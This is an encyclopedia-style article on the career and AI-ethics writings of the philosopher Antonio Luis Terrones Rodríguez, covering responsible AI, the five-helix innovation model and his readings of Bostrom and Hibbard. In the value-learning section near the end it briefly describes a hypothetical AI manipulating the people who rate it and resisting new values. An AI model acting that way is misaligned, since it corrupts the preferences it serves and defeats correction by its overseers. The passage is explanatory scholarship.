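# Antonio Luis Terrones Rodríguez: career and writings on the ethics of artificial intelligence

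## Education, posts and teachers

Antonio Luis Terrones Rodríguez is a Spanish moral philosopher who writes about how people ought to design, use and govern artificial intelligence (AI). He began publishing articles on the subject in 2018, nearly all of them in Spanish, in journals from Spain and Latin America. His central proposal is "responsible AI" (*inteligencia artificial responsable*), the idea that citizens should deliberate with engineers and companies about what AI is for. He belongs to a school of moral philosophers around Adela Cortina at the University of Valencia, who have their own theory of what makes a norm valid and in recent years have applied it to AI.

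Public information about his career comes mostly from university web pages and the short author notes in journals, which authors normally supply themselves. These sources are fairly good evidence for the order of his posts, but much weaker evidence for when each one began and ended.

### Degrees and posts

Terrones took his first degree, a *licenciatura* in philosophy, at the University of Murcia. He also holds a master's for secondary-school teachers from Murcia and a master's in Ethics and Democracy from Valencia, where he later took his doctorate in the same field. Universidad Loyola's staff page, *Terrones Rodríguez, Antonio Luis*, lists all four degrees but dates only the doctorate, to 2021. He must have finished the philosophy degree and the Valencia master's by mid-2018, because both appear in his author note to *Inteligencia artificial y ética de la responsabilidad* (Terrones Rodríguez,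 2018).

By then he was in Quito, at the Pontifical Catholic University of Ecuador, writing a thesis on the ethical challenges of AI. *Deliberación, responsabilidad y prudencia* (2018), a second article from that year, lists the same affiliation. In *Inteligencia artificial, responsabilidad y compromiso cívico y democrático* (2020), which he submitted in February 2019, he describes himself as *profesor titular*, a regular teaching post, in the university's School of Philosophy. He wrote that article as part of a project on the normative ethics of existence led by his colleague Dennis Schutijser. Neither the articles nor Loyola's page gives the year he arrived in Ecuador or the year he left.

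Terrones Rodríguez (2020) worked on his thesis, *Inteligencia artificial responsable. Humanismo tecnológico y ciencia cívica*, for about four years. In it, he dates the start of the work to 2016 and thanks three colleagues from his time in Ecuador, including Schutijser, for encouraging him to continue despite difficulties in his job. The title page is dated September 2020, but the Valencia repository lists the same thesis as Terrones Rodríguez (2021). He submitted it there on 11 January 2021, and it was catalogued the next day and made available on 13 January. Neither the thesis nor the repository gives the date of the defence.

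After his doctorate, Terrones Rodríguez received a Margarita Salas grant, which Spain's Ministry of Universities funds with European Union recovery money to train recent doctoral graduates. He acknowledges the grant in *Inteligencia artificial sostenible y quíntuple hélice* (Terrones Rodríguez, 2024) and gives two affiliations: the University of Valencia and the Institute of Philosophy of the Spanish National Research Council (CSIC). The author note in *El valor de la ética aplicada en los estudios de ingeniería* (Terrones Rodríguez and Rocha Bernardi, 2024), written with the Brazilian philosopher Mariana Rocha Bernardi, places him in the institute's Applied Ethics Group. According to CSIC's *Applied Ethics Group (GEA)* page, the group's fields include bioethics, robot ethics, research integrity and transhumanism, and its members organise their work around participation, interdisciplinarity,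 deliberation and dissemination. Terrones had been arguing for the first three since his time in Quito, so the group suited him. Neither article gives the dates of the grant, and together they establish only that he held the postdoctoral post around 2024.

Loyola's page also lists two funded research projects. One, on value engineering in AI systems, ran at CSIC from 2022 to 2024. The page gives only its title, code and years, so his part in it is unknown. The other, on cordial ethics and inclusive democracy in a technological society, runs from 2023 to 2026 and is the Valencia half of a joint project with the Universitat Jaume I in Castellón. The Castellón half, described on a University of Porto page, has a separate team and a code ending in C22, while the Valencia code ends in C21. In *¿Es la seguridad moralmente relevante para la inteligencia artificial confiable?* (2024), Terrones gives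 the C22 code beside the Valencia title, almost certainly by mistake.

His role in the Valencia project seems modest. The Universitat de València's *Work group* page lists him among the collaborators from other institutions, separately from the main and participating researchers. The same short list includes Cortina and Diego Gracia, the physician and philosopher whose writings on bioethics Terrones had used years before.

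As of June 2026 he was a tenure-track assistant professor of moral philosophy at Loyola, a private Jesuit university in Andalusia. He belongs to the Department of Humanities and Philosophy and has taught a course called "Humanism and Basic Ethics". He probably moved there after the 2024 articles, which still list him at Valencia and CSIC, but the page gives no starting date. *Perspectivas éticas aplicadas sobre el campo de la inteligencia artificial* (2025) also lists him at Valencia, but the journal had accepted it in January 2020, so it doesn't show where he was working in 2025.

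### How he came to artificial intelligence

None of his degrees is in computing. He does not explain in his thesis acknowledgements why he chose AI, and the only hint there is that he thanks his supervisor, Francisco Arenas Dolz, for guiding him in such a new field of knowledge. His earliest articles are the place to look for his reasons.

The Colombian journal *Cuestiones de Filosofía* received the first of them on 23 February 2017, at most fourteen months after he began the thesis. The printed text is probably a later revision, since it cites a 2017 work by the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Much of it describes AI as general books on automation did at the time. Terrones Rodríguez discusses Deep Blue, Google's self-driving car, software that trades shares, and Agrobot, a company from Huelva whose machines pick strawberries in place of farm workers. He says little about how the systems work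 and is more interested in what they will do to jobs, medicine and war. He rejects both hostility to technology and the belief that technology is beyond moral judgment.

He turned for an answer to Hans Jonas, the German-born philosopher whose principle of responsibility holds that growing technical power creates duties towards future people and everything vulnerable to that power. Jonas recommended a "heuristics of fear", meaning that when the stakes are very high, people should give the bad forecast more weight than the good one. Terrones placed the same passage from Jonas on caution at the head of this first article and of the introduction to his 2020 thesis, which also has a whole chapter on Jonas. He seems to have come to AI as the latest case of an older question about technical power.

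In his second article of 2018, Terrones Rodríguez asked who should write an ethics for AI. He proposed a working group from several disciplines that would follow a model from medicine, a choice he concedes readers may find odd. He takes from Gracia the advice to treat hard cases as problems, which usually have several possible courses of action, rather than as dilemmas with one right option and one wrong one. Finding those courses of action requires other people's perspectives. He calls this process deliberation, and in his thesis he extends it from experts to citizens.

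### Teachers, and authors he only cites

Arenas Dolz is the only teacher named in the documents. He connects Terrones directly to the Valencia school, because he and Jesús Conill, another of its philosophers, wrote a 2010 work that Terrones Rodríguez and Rocha Bernardi draw on for the social character of the professions. Terrones quite likely first heard the school's ideas in his master's classes at Valencia, but the names of his lecturers there are not on record, so Cortina, Conill and Gracia are not known to have taught him. He cites them, as he does Jonas, and Cortina and Gracia later became his colleagues in the cordial ethics project.

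Terrones Rodríguez first took from Cortina a view of applied ethics, the part of moral philosophy that deals with particular fields such as medicine, business or engineering. Cortina holds that the philosopher should start inside an activity, find the moral principles people there already rely on, and work out what form a common principle takes in that setting. She argued in a 1996 article against the more obvious method of taking a general principle and applying it to cases, and Terrones Rodríguez follows her. Her approach requires working with the people who do the activity, since they have the information. She calls it critical hermeneutics, meaning the interpretation and criticism of a practice. She also holds that each of the great ethical theories is one-sided, and Terrones Rodríguez concludes that an ethics of AI should draw on several. He has mixed Aristotle, Kant and Jonas quite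 freely ever since.

The common principle comes from discourse ethics, which the German philosophers Karl-Otto Apel and Jürgen Habermas created. In this theory, a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could accept it in a fair discussion. "Fair" means roughly that everyone with something at stake may speak and object, nobody is under pressure, and only the quality of the arguments decides. For example, if a hospital wants software to rank the patients on a waiting list, the theory requires it to ask whether patients, families and staff could all accept the ranking rule after hearing one another out, even if the ranking saves money or an ethics expert approves of it.

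Apel and Habermas's theory has trouble with people who cannot take part in discussion, most clearly those not yet born. Jonas's principle covers them directly, which is a good reason to want both. But combining the two takes some work, because Jonas derives duty from a metaphysics of being, while Apel and Habermas derive it from what people could agree to.

A research group at the Universitat de València has the stated aim of transforming discourse ethics and correcting its deficiencies. Cordial ethics (*ética cordial*, from the Latin word for heart) is Cortina's version of discourse ethics, which adds feeling, esteem and mutual recognition to argument. It rests on the idea that a person can follow every step of an argument for a norm and still feel no motivation to act on it.

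Cortina (2024), in *¿Ética o ideología de la inteligencia artificial?*, suggests that understanding a moral law takes a human body and a moral sense closely tied to it. She illustrates this with H. G. Wells's novel *The Island of Doctor Moreau*, in which Moreau reshapes animals by surgery and has a reciter remind them daily of a human law, but they eventually kill him and return to the jungle. She also borrows from Kant four natural dispositions without which nobody could hear the call of duty: moral feeling, conscience, love of one's neighbour and respect for oneself.

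One may object that feelings are partial, since people care more for those close to them, and that discourse ethics was meant to correct this. Cortina has at least the beginning of a reply in her distinction between a base and a foundation. The dispositions are the base, without which no one could take in a moral law, while the obligation itself rests on the law, which is its foundation. A strong feeling would then not be enough to make a norm valid. Accordingly, she regards the suggestion that people might educate machines in moral values as pure speculation for now.

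Many researchers share this programme. On Universitat Jaume I's *Research projects* page, the researchers in Castellón credit Cortina's direction for the discursive model they now apply to AI. Elsa González-Esteban, one of the two leaders of the Castellón half of the joint project, is also the first editor of *Ética y democracia desde la razón cordial* (González-Esteban, Siurana Aparisi and colleagues, 2019), a collective volume with a prologue by Cortina.

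Terrones moved gradually towards the centre of this programme. In 2018 he quoted Cortina on applied ethics and on "active respect", a positive interest in understanding other people's life plans, but he took his main principle from Jonas. No chapter or section heading in the thesis names a Valencia philosopher, and Habermas appears in the thesis only as a critic of genetic enhancement. By 2024, Terrones Rodríguez and Rocha Bernardi were instead basing their case for teaching ethics to engineers on discourse ethics, and they wanted engineers to acquire a "cordial" character. The change coincides with his return to Valencia and with the cordial ethics project, though he does not connect them himself.

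### Main publications

Several of the articles run parallel to parts of the thesis, so the list covers less separate ground than the titles suggest. The one in English is an example. Terrones Rodríguez (2021), in *The Status Quo of José Ortega y Gasset's Supernatural Concepts*, deals with what the Spanish philosopher called *sobrenaturaleza*, the artificial world that people build on top of nature, which is also the topic of a section in the first chapter of the thesis. ("Supernatural" is a misleading translation.)

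- 2018: *Inteligencia artificial y ética de la responsabilidad*, in *Cuestiones de Filosofía* (Colombia), on Jonas and AI.
- 2018: *Deliberación, responsabilidad y prudencia*, in *Revista Estudios* (Costa Rica), on how to build an applied ethics of AI.
- 2020: *Inteligencia artificial, responsabilidad y compromiso cívico y democrático*, in *Revista CTS* (Argentina), an article-length statement of responsible AI.
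- 2021: *Inteligencia artificial responsable*, the doctoral thesis, 464 pages.
- 2021: the article on Ortega y Gasset, in the *Journal of Autonomous Intelligence*.
- 2024: *Inteligencia artificial sostenible y quíntuple hélice*, in *Areté* (Peru), on innovation and the environmental cost of AI.
- 2024: *¿Es la seguridad moralmente relevante para la inteligencia artificial confiable?*, in *Revista de Filosofía* (Spain), on trust and dignity.
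- 2024: *El valor de la ética aplicada en los estudios de ingeniería*, with Rocha Bernardi, in *Sophia* (Ecuador).
- 2024: an article with Marcos Jiménez González on distrust of AI in films from 2019 to 2023, in *Enrahonar* (Spain), the only article on the Universidad Loyola page.
- 2025: *Perspectivas éticas aplicadas sobre el campo de la inteligencia artificial*, in *Pensamiento* (Spain), on four theorists of AI. It belongs with the work of 2020 in spite of its date.

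Apart from the thesis, no book that he wrote or edited has been found. Loyola's page lists none, but it lists only one of his articles, so a book could easily be missing from it.

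## Responsible AI and the five-helix model of innovation

Terrones Rodríguez sets out his main proposal in the fifth chapter of his doctoral thesis, where he spends nearly a hundred pages drawing together ideas he had been publishing since 2018. His argument is roughly that technology is a human activity that involves political choices, and that it has become powerful enough to affect people not yet born and the rest of the living world. In his view, this power brings duties that experts and companies cannot meet by themselves. The people affected must therefore take part in the decisions, and AI innovation must be organized so that they can. Each step of the argument draws on other people's work. His own contribution is mainly to combine the steps and to claim that earlier writers on responsible AI had not given the idea a proper philosophical foundation.

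### Technology as a human activity

The argument starts from technological humanism, the view that technology is a human activity with limits and should be judged by what it does for human beings. In *Humanismo tecnológico*, Terrones (2019) had already presented this view as the basis for responsible AI. In the thesis he supports it with Ortega y Gasset's idea that people remake nature in order to live well, and with the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon's claim that the opposition between culture and technology is false because machines contain human effort. He therefore does not try to defend humanity against the machine. He also rejects the determinism of Jacques Ellul, who described technology as a closed system that develops by itself with people as its parts. His position requires this, since nobody could be held responsible if Ellul were right.

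For the political side, Terrones Rodríguez draws on the physicist Jean-Marc Lévy-Leblond, who argued against the idea that science is neutral. Scientists who deny responsibility for the harm their work does still accept praise for the good, outside interests influence what they study, and they live in the same society as everyone else. Terrones Rodríguez also gives the example of a tool that Amazon began building in 2014 to sort job applications. A year later, the company found that the tool treated women unfairly because it had learned from ten years of data that came mostly from men. He doesn't think gender should be deleted from the data, because people need it to find and correct the discrimination.

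### What he takes from Jonas

In Jonas's account, older ethics dealt with the immediate effects of people's actions on those near them. Modern technology has effects much further away, some of them irreversible, so nature and future generations are now vulnerable to it. Jonas reversed Kant's "you can, because you must", arguing that we must because we can and already do. His model was the parent, who owes care to a child without expecting anything back, just as we can expect nothing back from future people.

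With the heuristics of fear, Jonas wanted people to imagine the distant effects of a technology and then let themselves be moved by what they imagined. He gave more weight to forecasts of harm because harm is easier to recognise than good, and people disagree less about it. The worst outcomes he had in mind were extinction and a change that destroyed what makes people moral beings.

The thesis combines Terrones Rodríguez's two 2018 articles, the first on Jonas and the second on deliberation, but changes what he took from Jonas. Jonas wrote mostly about the biosphere, while Terrones Rodríguez is more concerned with social, political and economic life, where he thinks the effects of AI are easiest to see. He takes Jonas's duty to preserve humanity to be about human well-being in a broad sense, and considers it exaggerated to read it as a warning about machines that exterminate people.

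Terrones departs most from Jonas on the foundation of duty. Jonas derived duty from the value of being itself. He argued that human beings ought to continue to exist because existence is better than nothing and they are the ones who can recognise value. Terrones remarks that this reasoning leads to a conservative and biological position and can become dogmatic. His list of what responsible AI should inherit from Jonas includes care for the vulnerable, commitment to the future and suspicion of progress, but not the metaphysics.

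He reports several criticisms, most of them through a 2004 article by Amán Rosales Rodríguez. Paolo Becchi thinks the duty to preserve the species is closer to a biological imperative than a moral one. W. E. Müller denies that an "ought" can be derived directly from what exists, and suspects that Jonas brought in fear to fill the gap. M. H. Werner objects that Jonas never explains what he means by a "genuine" human life. Richard Bernstein's criticism, the most damaging for a democratic theory, is that modeling the relationship between rulers and citizens on that between parents and children could lead to paternalism or government by a small group of experts.

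Terrones accepts that Jonas's thought needs enriching and updating, and calls it a first step, but he does not answer these objections one by one. His emphasis on participation works as a reply to Bernstein, though he doesn't present it as one. Becchi's and Müller's objections are harder to answer. Without Jonas's metaphysics, something else has to explain why anyone owes anything to future people, and a list of his conclusions won't do that. Terrones is also inconsistent about what kind of duty Jonas's imperative expresses. He first calls it categorical, meaning that it binds everyone whatever they want, but some fifteen pages later he calls it hypothetical, which would mean that it binds only people who already want humanity to continue.

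### Why the public has to take part

In a large technical project, it is often very hard to find out who is responsible for a result. Terrones Rodríguez gives three reasons, which he takes from the philosopher Antonio Diéguez. Networks of companies, funders, university departments and public bodies make the decisions, and each member can blame another. A project's effects depend on circumstances that are difficult to predict. Technocratic habits also discourage people from asking what a project is for. Terrones Rodríguez adds that few engineers have any training in ethics.

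This is a good case against leaving everything to experts, but it does not show that the public must take part. A strict regulator, or a law that made one company liable for all the harm, would also deal with blame being spread among many parties. Terrones considers regulation when he discusses four political attitudes to technology, taken from a 2007 report by Daniel Sarewitz and Thomas Karas. He finds the sceptical attitude, with its call for public oversight, the most acceptable, but worries that too much regulation could erode democratic principles. He says little about how that would happen.

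His better reason for the proposal is democratic. He treats scientific knowledge as a public resource and borrows from Miguel Ángel Quintanilla the idea of a full technological democracy, in which citizens have a right to help design, evaluate and control technology, as well as decide how to use it. Terrones Rodríguez also starts from politics in his 2020 article for *Revista CTS*, which suggests that he considers the democratic argument the proposal's main support.

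### Dignum and the Montreal Declaration

Terrones names two earlier uses of the term "responsible AI", by the computer scientist Virginia Dignum and in the Montreal Declaration of 2018, a Canadian statement of principles for developing AI. He considers both "weak" versions of the idea because neither rests on a definite ethical theory or offers a concrete framework for deliberation.

This criticism is only partly fair to Dignum, judging by Terrones Rodríguez's own summary of her work. Her account relies on training and codes of conduct that enable people and institutions to take responsibility, on AI systems that can act on human values and justify what they do, and on participation by those with a stake in the result. She holds that interactive systems call for accountability, adaptive ones for transparency and autonomous ones for responsibility. She also wants people to deliberate while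 they analyse, design and introduce a system, but he finds no description of who would meet, where, and under what rules.

The lack of a single ethical theory may not be a fault either. Dignum recognises that societies hold different moral values, which is a reason not to build on one theory. Terrones himself writes that deliberation is necessary because no ethical theory is perfect. He discusses works by Dignum from 2013 to 2018, so his verdict does not cover her later work.

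His criticism of the Declaration is less clear. He says it lacks a particular ethical theory, but also that it is exclusively deontological, meaning concerned only with duties and rules. He complains that both predecessors neglect human rights, the United Nations' development goals and the limits of the planet. Yet the values he lists from the Declaration include sustainable development and democratic participation, and he praises its deliberative spirit.

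Terrones differs from Dignum in placing responsibility with the people and institutions that make an AI system, whereas she leaves room for moral reasoning inside the system itself. His complaint about foundations is weaker, since he has set aside the foundation that Jonas provided.

### How the model is meant to work

The framework that Terrones offers is an "open and responsible model of innovation". Much of it comes from responsible research and innovation, a programme that the European Commission has promoted. In René von Schomberg's 2011 definition, this is a process in which innovators and the rest of society respond to one another, so that the results are ethically acceptable, sustainable and socially desirable. Terrones Rodríguez adopts four requirements from Jack Stilgoe and colleagues:

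- Anticipation: researchers look for possible effects early. Terrones connects this with Jonas's call for a science of hypothetical prediction.
- Reflexivity: they examine the values and assumptions behind their own work.
- Inclusion: people from outside the laboratory take part.
- Responsiveness: the project can change direction when circumstances or public values require it.

The five-helix model, which Terrones takes from Elias Carayannis and David Campbell, is about whose knowledge should go into a project. A "helix" is a part of society that produces knowledge. An older model included only the market, the state and the universities, an arrangement that Terrones thinks kept knowledge inside closed groups. The fourth helix, the community, adds culture, values and what people know from their own lives. The fifth, the natural environment, sets limits that any innovation has to respect and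 presents problems that can prompt new ideas. Knowledge is supposed to circulate, so that each helix builds on what another produces. Terrones says much more about the community and the environment than about the original three helices.

Citizens would take part through civic science, research in which they help set questions and judge results. They would gain democratic skills by doing so. The term goes back to Patrick Geddes, a Scottish town planner who in 1915 wanted planners to walk through a city and listen to its residents before proposing anything. Terrones Rodríguez (2020) presents open laboratories as the place for this work in *Inteligencia artificial responsable y ciencia cívica*.

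He describes three existing laboratories in the thesis. Medialab-Prado in Madrid issues open calls, and anyone may join a working group to produce a project. Santalab, in the Argentine city of Santa Fe, is a provincial government programme that brings citizens' initiatives together. LabIN, which the University of Granada promotes, collects ideas through a largely digital network and develops prototypes. A similar AI laboratory would bring engineers together with the people affected by a system to test solutions as well as discuss them. The examples show that such laboratories can exist and attract participants, but they are much weaker evidence that they can influence AI systems, since he mentions none that any of the three changed.

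For the discussion itself, he starts from Habermas's conditions for a fair discussion, then moves some way from him towards writers on planning and social science who distrust general procedures. He takes from Bent Flyvbjerg an emphasis on *phronesis*, Aristotle's word for practical wisdom, which means judging a particular case well instead of looking for a law that covers every case.

### Sustainable AI as a test case

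The environmental helix most distinguishes the model from other accounts. Terrones Rodríguez (2024) applies the five helices to sustainable AI. He cites the philosopher Aimee van Wynsberghe's distinction between AI for sustainability, which means using AI to reach environmental goals, and the sustainability of AI, which concerns the resources AI consumes.

Most of the environmental examples in Terrones Rodríguez's thesis were of AI helping. It can warn governments about drought and reduce buildings' energy use, and a project called ARIES maps the benefits people get from ecosystems. But he also wrote that AI designers must respect "planetary boundaries", nine limits that 28 scientists, including Johan Rockström, proposed in 2009. They include limits on climate change, freshwater use and changes in land use. He also took from Jonas the advice not to look only at technology's *brillos*, its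 bright side. Terrones Rodríguez (2023) opened the abstract of a later article with much the same image, "the glimmer of benefits".

Van Wynsberghe's distinction makes the choices harder because one project can belong to both categories. Suppose a company wants to build a data centre in a dry region, partly to run a model that forecasts drought. The company knows what the centre will cost and who will pay for the forecasts. The government knows how much electricity the grid can spare and who already holds rights to the water. University researchers can measure what the centre would consume and check whether the new forecasts are better than the old ones. Farmers know whether a forecast would arrive in time to change what they plant, and residents know how a water shortage affects them. The environmental helix adds the condition of the river and the aquifer.

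Under the European requirements, these people would meet before construction, while the company could still choose a smaller building, another site or a different way of cooling the machines. The company would also have to be willing to drop the plan. This is a clear improvement on asking only whether the forecasts work, because a technically good system can still be a bad idea in a particular place. It also gives farmers a role that a committee of engineers would probably not have given them.

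### Disagreement, nature and speed

Terrones Rodríguez is less clear about what happens if the farmers still object after all the meetings and the government still wants the data centre. He hopes for agreement, and he follows John Forester in thinking that groups with unequal power can find common ground. He also quotes Luis Vega Reñón's account of public deliberation, in which Vega Reñón admits that people do not always reach a consensus, but he provides no vote, veto or court of appeal for those cases. He accepts Larry Diamond's view that civil society tries to influence the state without replacing it, so the final decision presumably stays with the government. If so, the community has a right to be heard but no right to share in the decision, which falls short of full technological democracy.

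The environment cannot represent itself in discussions, a different difficulty that he does not address. In practice, he uses the planetary boundaries to represent it, but scientists draw those boundaries, and he concedes that their exact values are disputed and need careful handling. This gives experts back some of the authority that he wanted to spread more widely. A town also cannot work out from a limit for the whole Earth how much water one building may use. Future people, the main concern of Jonas's principle, cannot represent themselves either. A natural remedy, which the model does not rule out, would be to appoint a representative for each with a duty to argue their side.

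Speed is another problem. Terrones admits in his chapter on Jonas that technology moves so fast that people can't often anticipate it. He proposes that assessment begin at the design stage, continue as the technology develops, and change course when necessary. This suits data centres, which take years to build, better than software. A company can change a system for all its users in a day, while a citizen laboratory has to find participants, inform them and let them talk. Companies also change quickly. He offers OpenAI as an example of the more open approach and calls it a non-profit, but it had already created a profit-making arm in 2019, the year before he finished the thesis.

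Deliberation might keep up better if citizens set general conditions in advance and let a regulator check each system, but Terrones does not develop this option. He comes closest to an answer in his discussion of fear, where he says it may be better to give up dazzling benefits than to risk irreparable damage. That would be a reason to hold a system back until people had finished deliberating about it, but he does not give any of the five helices the authority to order the delay.

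## Whether ethics can be built into machines

Terrones Rodríguez places responsibility for AI with people. Some other writers also hope engineers could give a machine good values or design it to learn them. In his 2025 *Pensamiento* article, he assigns four theorists of AI to traditions in moral philosophy. He reads the inventor Ray Kurzweil as a hedonistic utilitarian, the philosopher Nick Bostrom as close to Kant, the philosopher Shannon Vallor as an Aristotelian, and Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, as a Kantian by way of John Rawls. He says these views are implicit in their work, so the labels are his interpretation.

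The article was finished by January 2020, so it reflects his views before the wide use of large language models, which learn to produce text from huge collections of writing. Most of the article repeats the fourth chapter of his thesis, where Terrones Rodríguez (2020) also discusses Rajakishore Nath and Vineet Sahu, two Indian researchers who deny that a machine can be a moral agent.

### Kurzweil and Vallor

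Utilitarians judge an action by how much it adds to everyone's happiness, and hedonists think happiness consists of pleasure and the absence of pain. Terrones bases his reading of Kurzweil on *The Singularity Is Near*, in which Kurzweil predicts that tiny robots in the digestive tract will let people eat whatever they like, and that a mind stored as a computer file will outlast its body. Terrones takes ageing and death to be the pain that Kurzweil wants to remove, and connects this aim with Epicurus, who thought a happy life was free from disturbance.

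The connection with Epicurus is weak. As Terrones Rodríguez himself notes in the thesis, Epicurus thought death should not disturb anyone. He wanted people to lose their fear of death, while Kurzweil wants to get rid of death. The passages support "hedonist" better than "utilitarian", because they don't show Kurzweil adding up gains and losses across different people, as a utilitarian would have to do.

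The label fits Vallor much better. Aristotle held that people become virtuous through practice, and Vallor worries that automation will take that practice away, which she calls moral deskilling. Terrones Rodríguez reports her three main examples: autonomous weapons, media that weaken people's attention, and robots that look after older people. A family that leaves all the care to a robot may lose the experience through which people learn to care for one another. Vallor wants designers to ask which human skills the technology could strengthen, but she does not want to restrict it.

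Vallor writes about human character, so she is an odd choice for a survey of ethics in machines. Terrones Rodríguez says in the introduction to the thesis that she defends putting ethical values into AI systems, but his own section on her does not support that claim.

### Whether Bostrom is a Kantian

Terrones finds Kantian ideas in two parts of Bostrom's work, a list of criteria for designing AI and the question of whether a machine could be an end in itself. Both come from *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter that Bostrom wrote with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2011). Terrones lists both authors in the article's bibliography but discusses the ideas as Bostrom's alone.

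Bostrom and Yudkowsky give practical reasons for the criteria, which include responsibility, transparency, auditability, incorruptibility and predictability. They imagine a bank whose algorithm is not given the race of mortgage applicants but still turns down black applicants, perhaps because it uses information about where they have lived. An auditor can discover this only if the algorithm is open to inspection. Predictability matters because it lets people plan their lives, much as legal precedent does. A utilitarian could accept all these criteria, so they do not make Bostrom a Kantian.

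The language of ends is better evidence, because Kant's principle forbids treating people merely as means. However, Bostrom and Yudkowsky say that ethical theories disagree about what it means to treat someone as an end. In their view, it certainly includes giving weight to the person's interests and may also include accepting strict prohibitions. A Kantian would insist on the prohibitions. They also think that anything able to feel pain, such as a mouse, has some moral status, whereas Kant based dignity on moral freedom.

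A being has moral status if it counts for its own sake. Bostrom and Yudkowsky propose two principles about it:

- Substrate non-discrimination: if two beings have the same functions and the same conscious experience, they have the same moral status, whatever their brains are made of.
- Ontogeny non-discrimination: if they differ only in how they came into existence, they also have the same moral status.

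The first principle does not imply that a computer could be conscious. Terrones reports both principles, but in the thesis he explains moral status as the question of whether machines have moral agency. Moral status is different from moral agency. A baby has moral status, because people owe it care, but it is not a moral agent, because nobody can hold it responsible for anything. Terrones also reproduces 23 principles for AI in the thesis and attributes them to Bostrom. They are actually the Asilomar principles, which came out of a 2017 conference organised by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit.

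In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom proposes that people specify a way of working out the right values and leave much of the working out to the system, an approach he calls indirect normativity. He reasons that moral beliefs have changed a great deal over the centuries, so today's beliefs probably contain mistakes, and a very powerful system built on them would make those mistakes permanent. One candidate method is Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", in which the system tries to find out what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly.

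Terrones Rodríguez takes this to mean that the superintelligence should decide which values are best. His reading goes too far, since in the passage he quotes, Bostrom hands over only "some" of the reasoning, and people still choose the method. It also makes the Kantian label harder to defend, because for Kant a moral agent finds the law through its own reason, and someone who obeyed a cleverer being's verdict would be following a law from outside. Starting from what people would want on reflection reduces this problem, but Kant did not base duty on wants.

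### How a machine might learn values

In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) begins with the trouble that fixed rules cause. He imagines a robot police officer who sees a hitman aiming at a victim. With a rule against harming people or letting them come to harm, the robot has no clear instruction. Hibbard instead uses a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number. His example has nine outcomes, with values from 0 if both people die to 1 if nobody is shot. For each action, the robot multiplies the value of each outcome by that outcome's probability and adds up the results. Shooting scores 0.764 and not shooting scores 0.36, so the robot shoots.

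Hibbard doubts that people can supply the numbers by writing down their own values. He relies on the survey of psychology in Muehlhauser and Helm's *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012). In one experiment they describe, men chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The researchers sometimes handed them the one they had rejected, and many of the men happily explained why they had preferred it.

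Value learning is the proposal that an AI system should infer human values from evidence. Hibbard divides the work between two systems. The first only observes people as they deal with the world and with separate assistants, each of which talks to one person. From these observations it builds a statistical model of the world that includes those people. The second system uses the model to estimate the rating, between 0 and 1, that each person would give to each future it could bring about. It then combines the ratings and takes the action with the best expected result.

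Such a system could raise its ratings by changing the people who give them. Hibbard's remedy is to have models of people as they are now explore and rate the future, instead of models of the people they would have become. The system would also relearn people's values from time to time, because nobody today would want to be governed by the prejudices of past centuries. Terrones Rodríguez mentions this periodic revision but not the danger of manipulation.

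In the introduction to the thesis, Terrones Rodríguez mistakenly says that learning values from experience is also known as deep learning. Deep learning trains neural networks with many layers to find patterns in data. Engineers can use it to recognise faces or play chess without the system having to learn anything about what people value. Value learning concerns what a system should aim at, and it does not have to use neural networks. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) studied systems that hold several possible utility functions and give each a probability.

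The difference matters because a system that learns values, unlike one that does ordinary pattern recognition, may resist new values once it has some, or manipulate the people teaching it. Armstrong found a full solution for systems that use probabilities in this way, but noted in 2015 that nobody yet knew how to build a general system of that type.

### Averages and the veil of ignorance

In the preface to his book, Hibbard says that he makes the case for utilitarian ethics in AI, and in the second chapter he answers four objections to it. Terrones Rodríguez presents him instead as a critic of utilitarianism who turns to Rawls to correct it, which the book does not support. Terrones treats three of the objections as Hibbard's own, including the complaint that utilitarians permit bad actions with good consequences. Hibbard also says that rules are ambiguous and that a utility function can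 settle conflicts between them, but Terrones attributes nearly the opposite view to him, that utilitarianism is an ethics of rules that leads to ambiguity.

Hibbard at first averaged people's ratings, but later in the book he does consider Rawls's approach as an alternative. Rawls asked what principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position they would have in it. He argued that they would guarantee equal basic liberties and allow economic inequality only where it most helped the worst off.

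A small invented example shows the difference. Three people rate two plans from 0 to 1, and a system has to choose one.

| How the system combines the ratings | First plan (0.9, 0.9, 0.1) | Second plan (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.63 | 0.60 | First |
| Lowest rating | 0.10 | 0.60 | Second |
| Average of square roots | 0.74 | 0.77 | Second |

Averaging lets the large gains of two people outweigh the third person's loss. Someone who did not know which of the three she would be might well prefer the second plan, because she would find any position in it acceptable. Rawls thought that people behind the veil would reason this cautiously. The economist John Harsanyi thought they should instead treat each position as equally likely, and so choose the first plan, which has the higher average.

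Hibbard tries the lowest rating and then rejects it. He thinks that a system which helped only the least contented would be politically unrealistic, and one person whom nothing could satisfy would stop it from helping anyone else. He settles on a compromise in which the system averages the ratings after applying a function *f* to each:

U = (*f*(u₁) + *f*(u₂) + … + *f*(uₙ)) / n

Here *f* always rises but flattens out, as the square root does, so raising a low rating counts for more than raising a high one by the same amount. If the third person rated the first plan at 0.3 instead of 0.1, that plan would have the higher average of square roots, 0.82 to 0.77, but its lowest rating would still be below the second plan's.

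Hibbard's formula still adds up how good the results are for different people, so it is utilitarian or very close to it. It does not treat Rawls's equal liberties separately. As Hibbard says, how well it protects a minority depends on which *f* the designers choose. Terrones has good reason to connect Rawls with Kant, since Rawls did so too, but not to connect Hibbard with Rawls. DeepMind (2020), Google's AI laboratory, came closer to Rawls when it suggested the veil as a way for people with different values to agree on principles for AI. In that proposal, the people themselves choose from behind the veil, and they choose principles rather than outcomes.

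### Superintelligence and the singularity

In the third chapter of the thesis, Terrones Rodríguez takes seriously the possibility of machines far cleverer than people. He adopts Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in practically every area of interest. Such a system might think faster than a person, combine many smaller systems, or reason in a qualitatively better way. He reports surveys in which experts gave a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2040 and a 90 per cent chance by 2075. He gives no date of his own, but warns that it is arrogant to assume no machine could surpass human intelligence.

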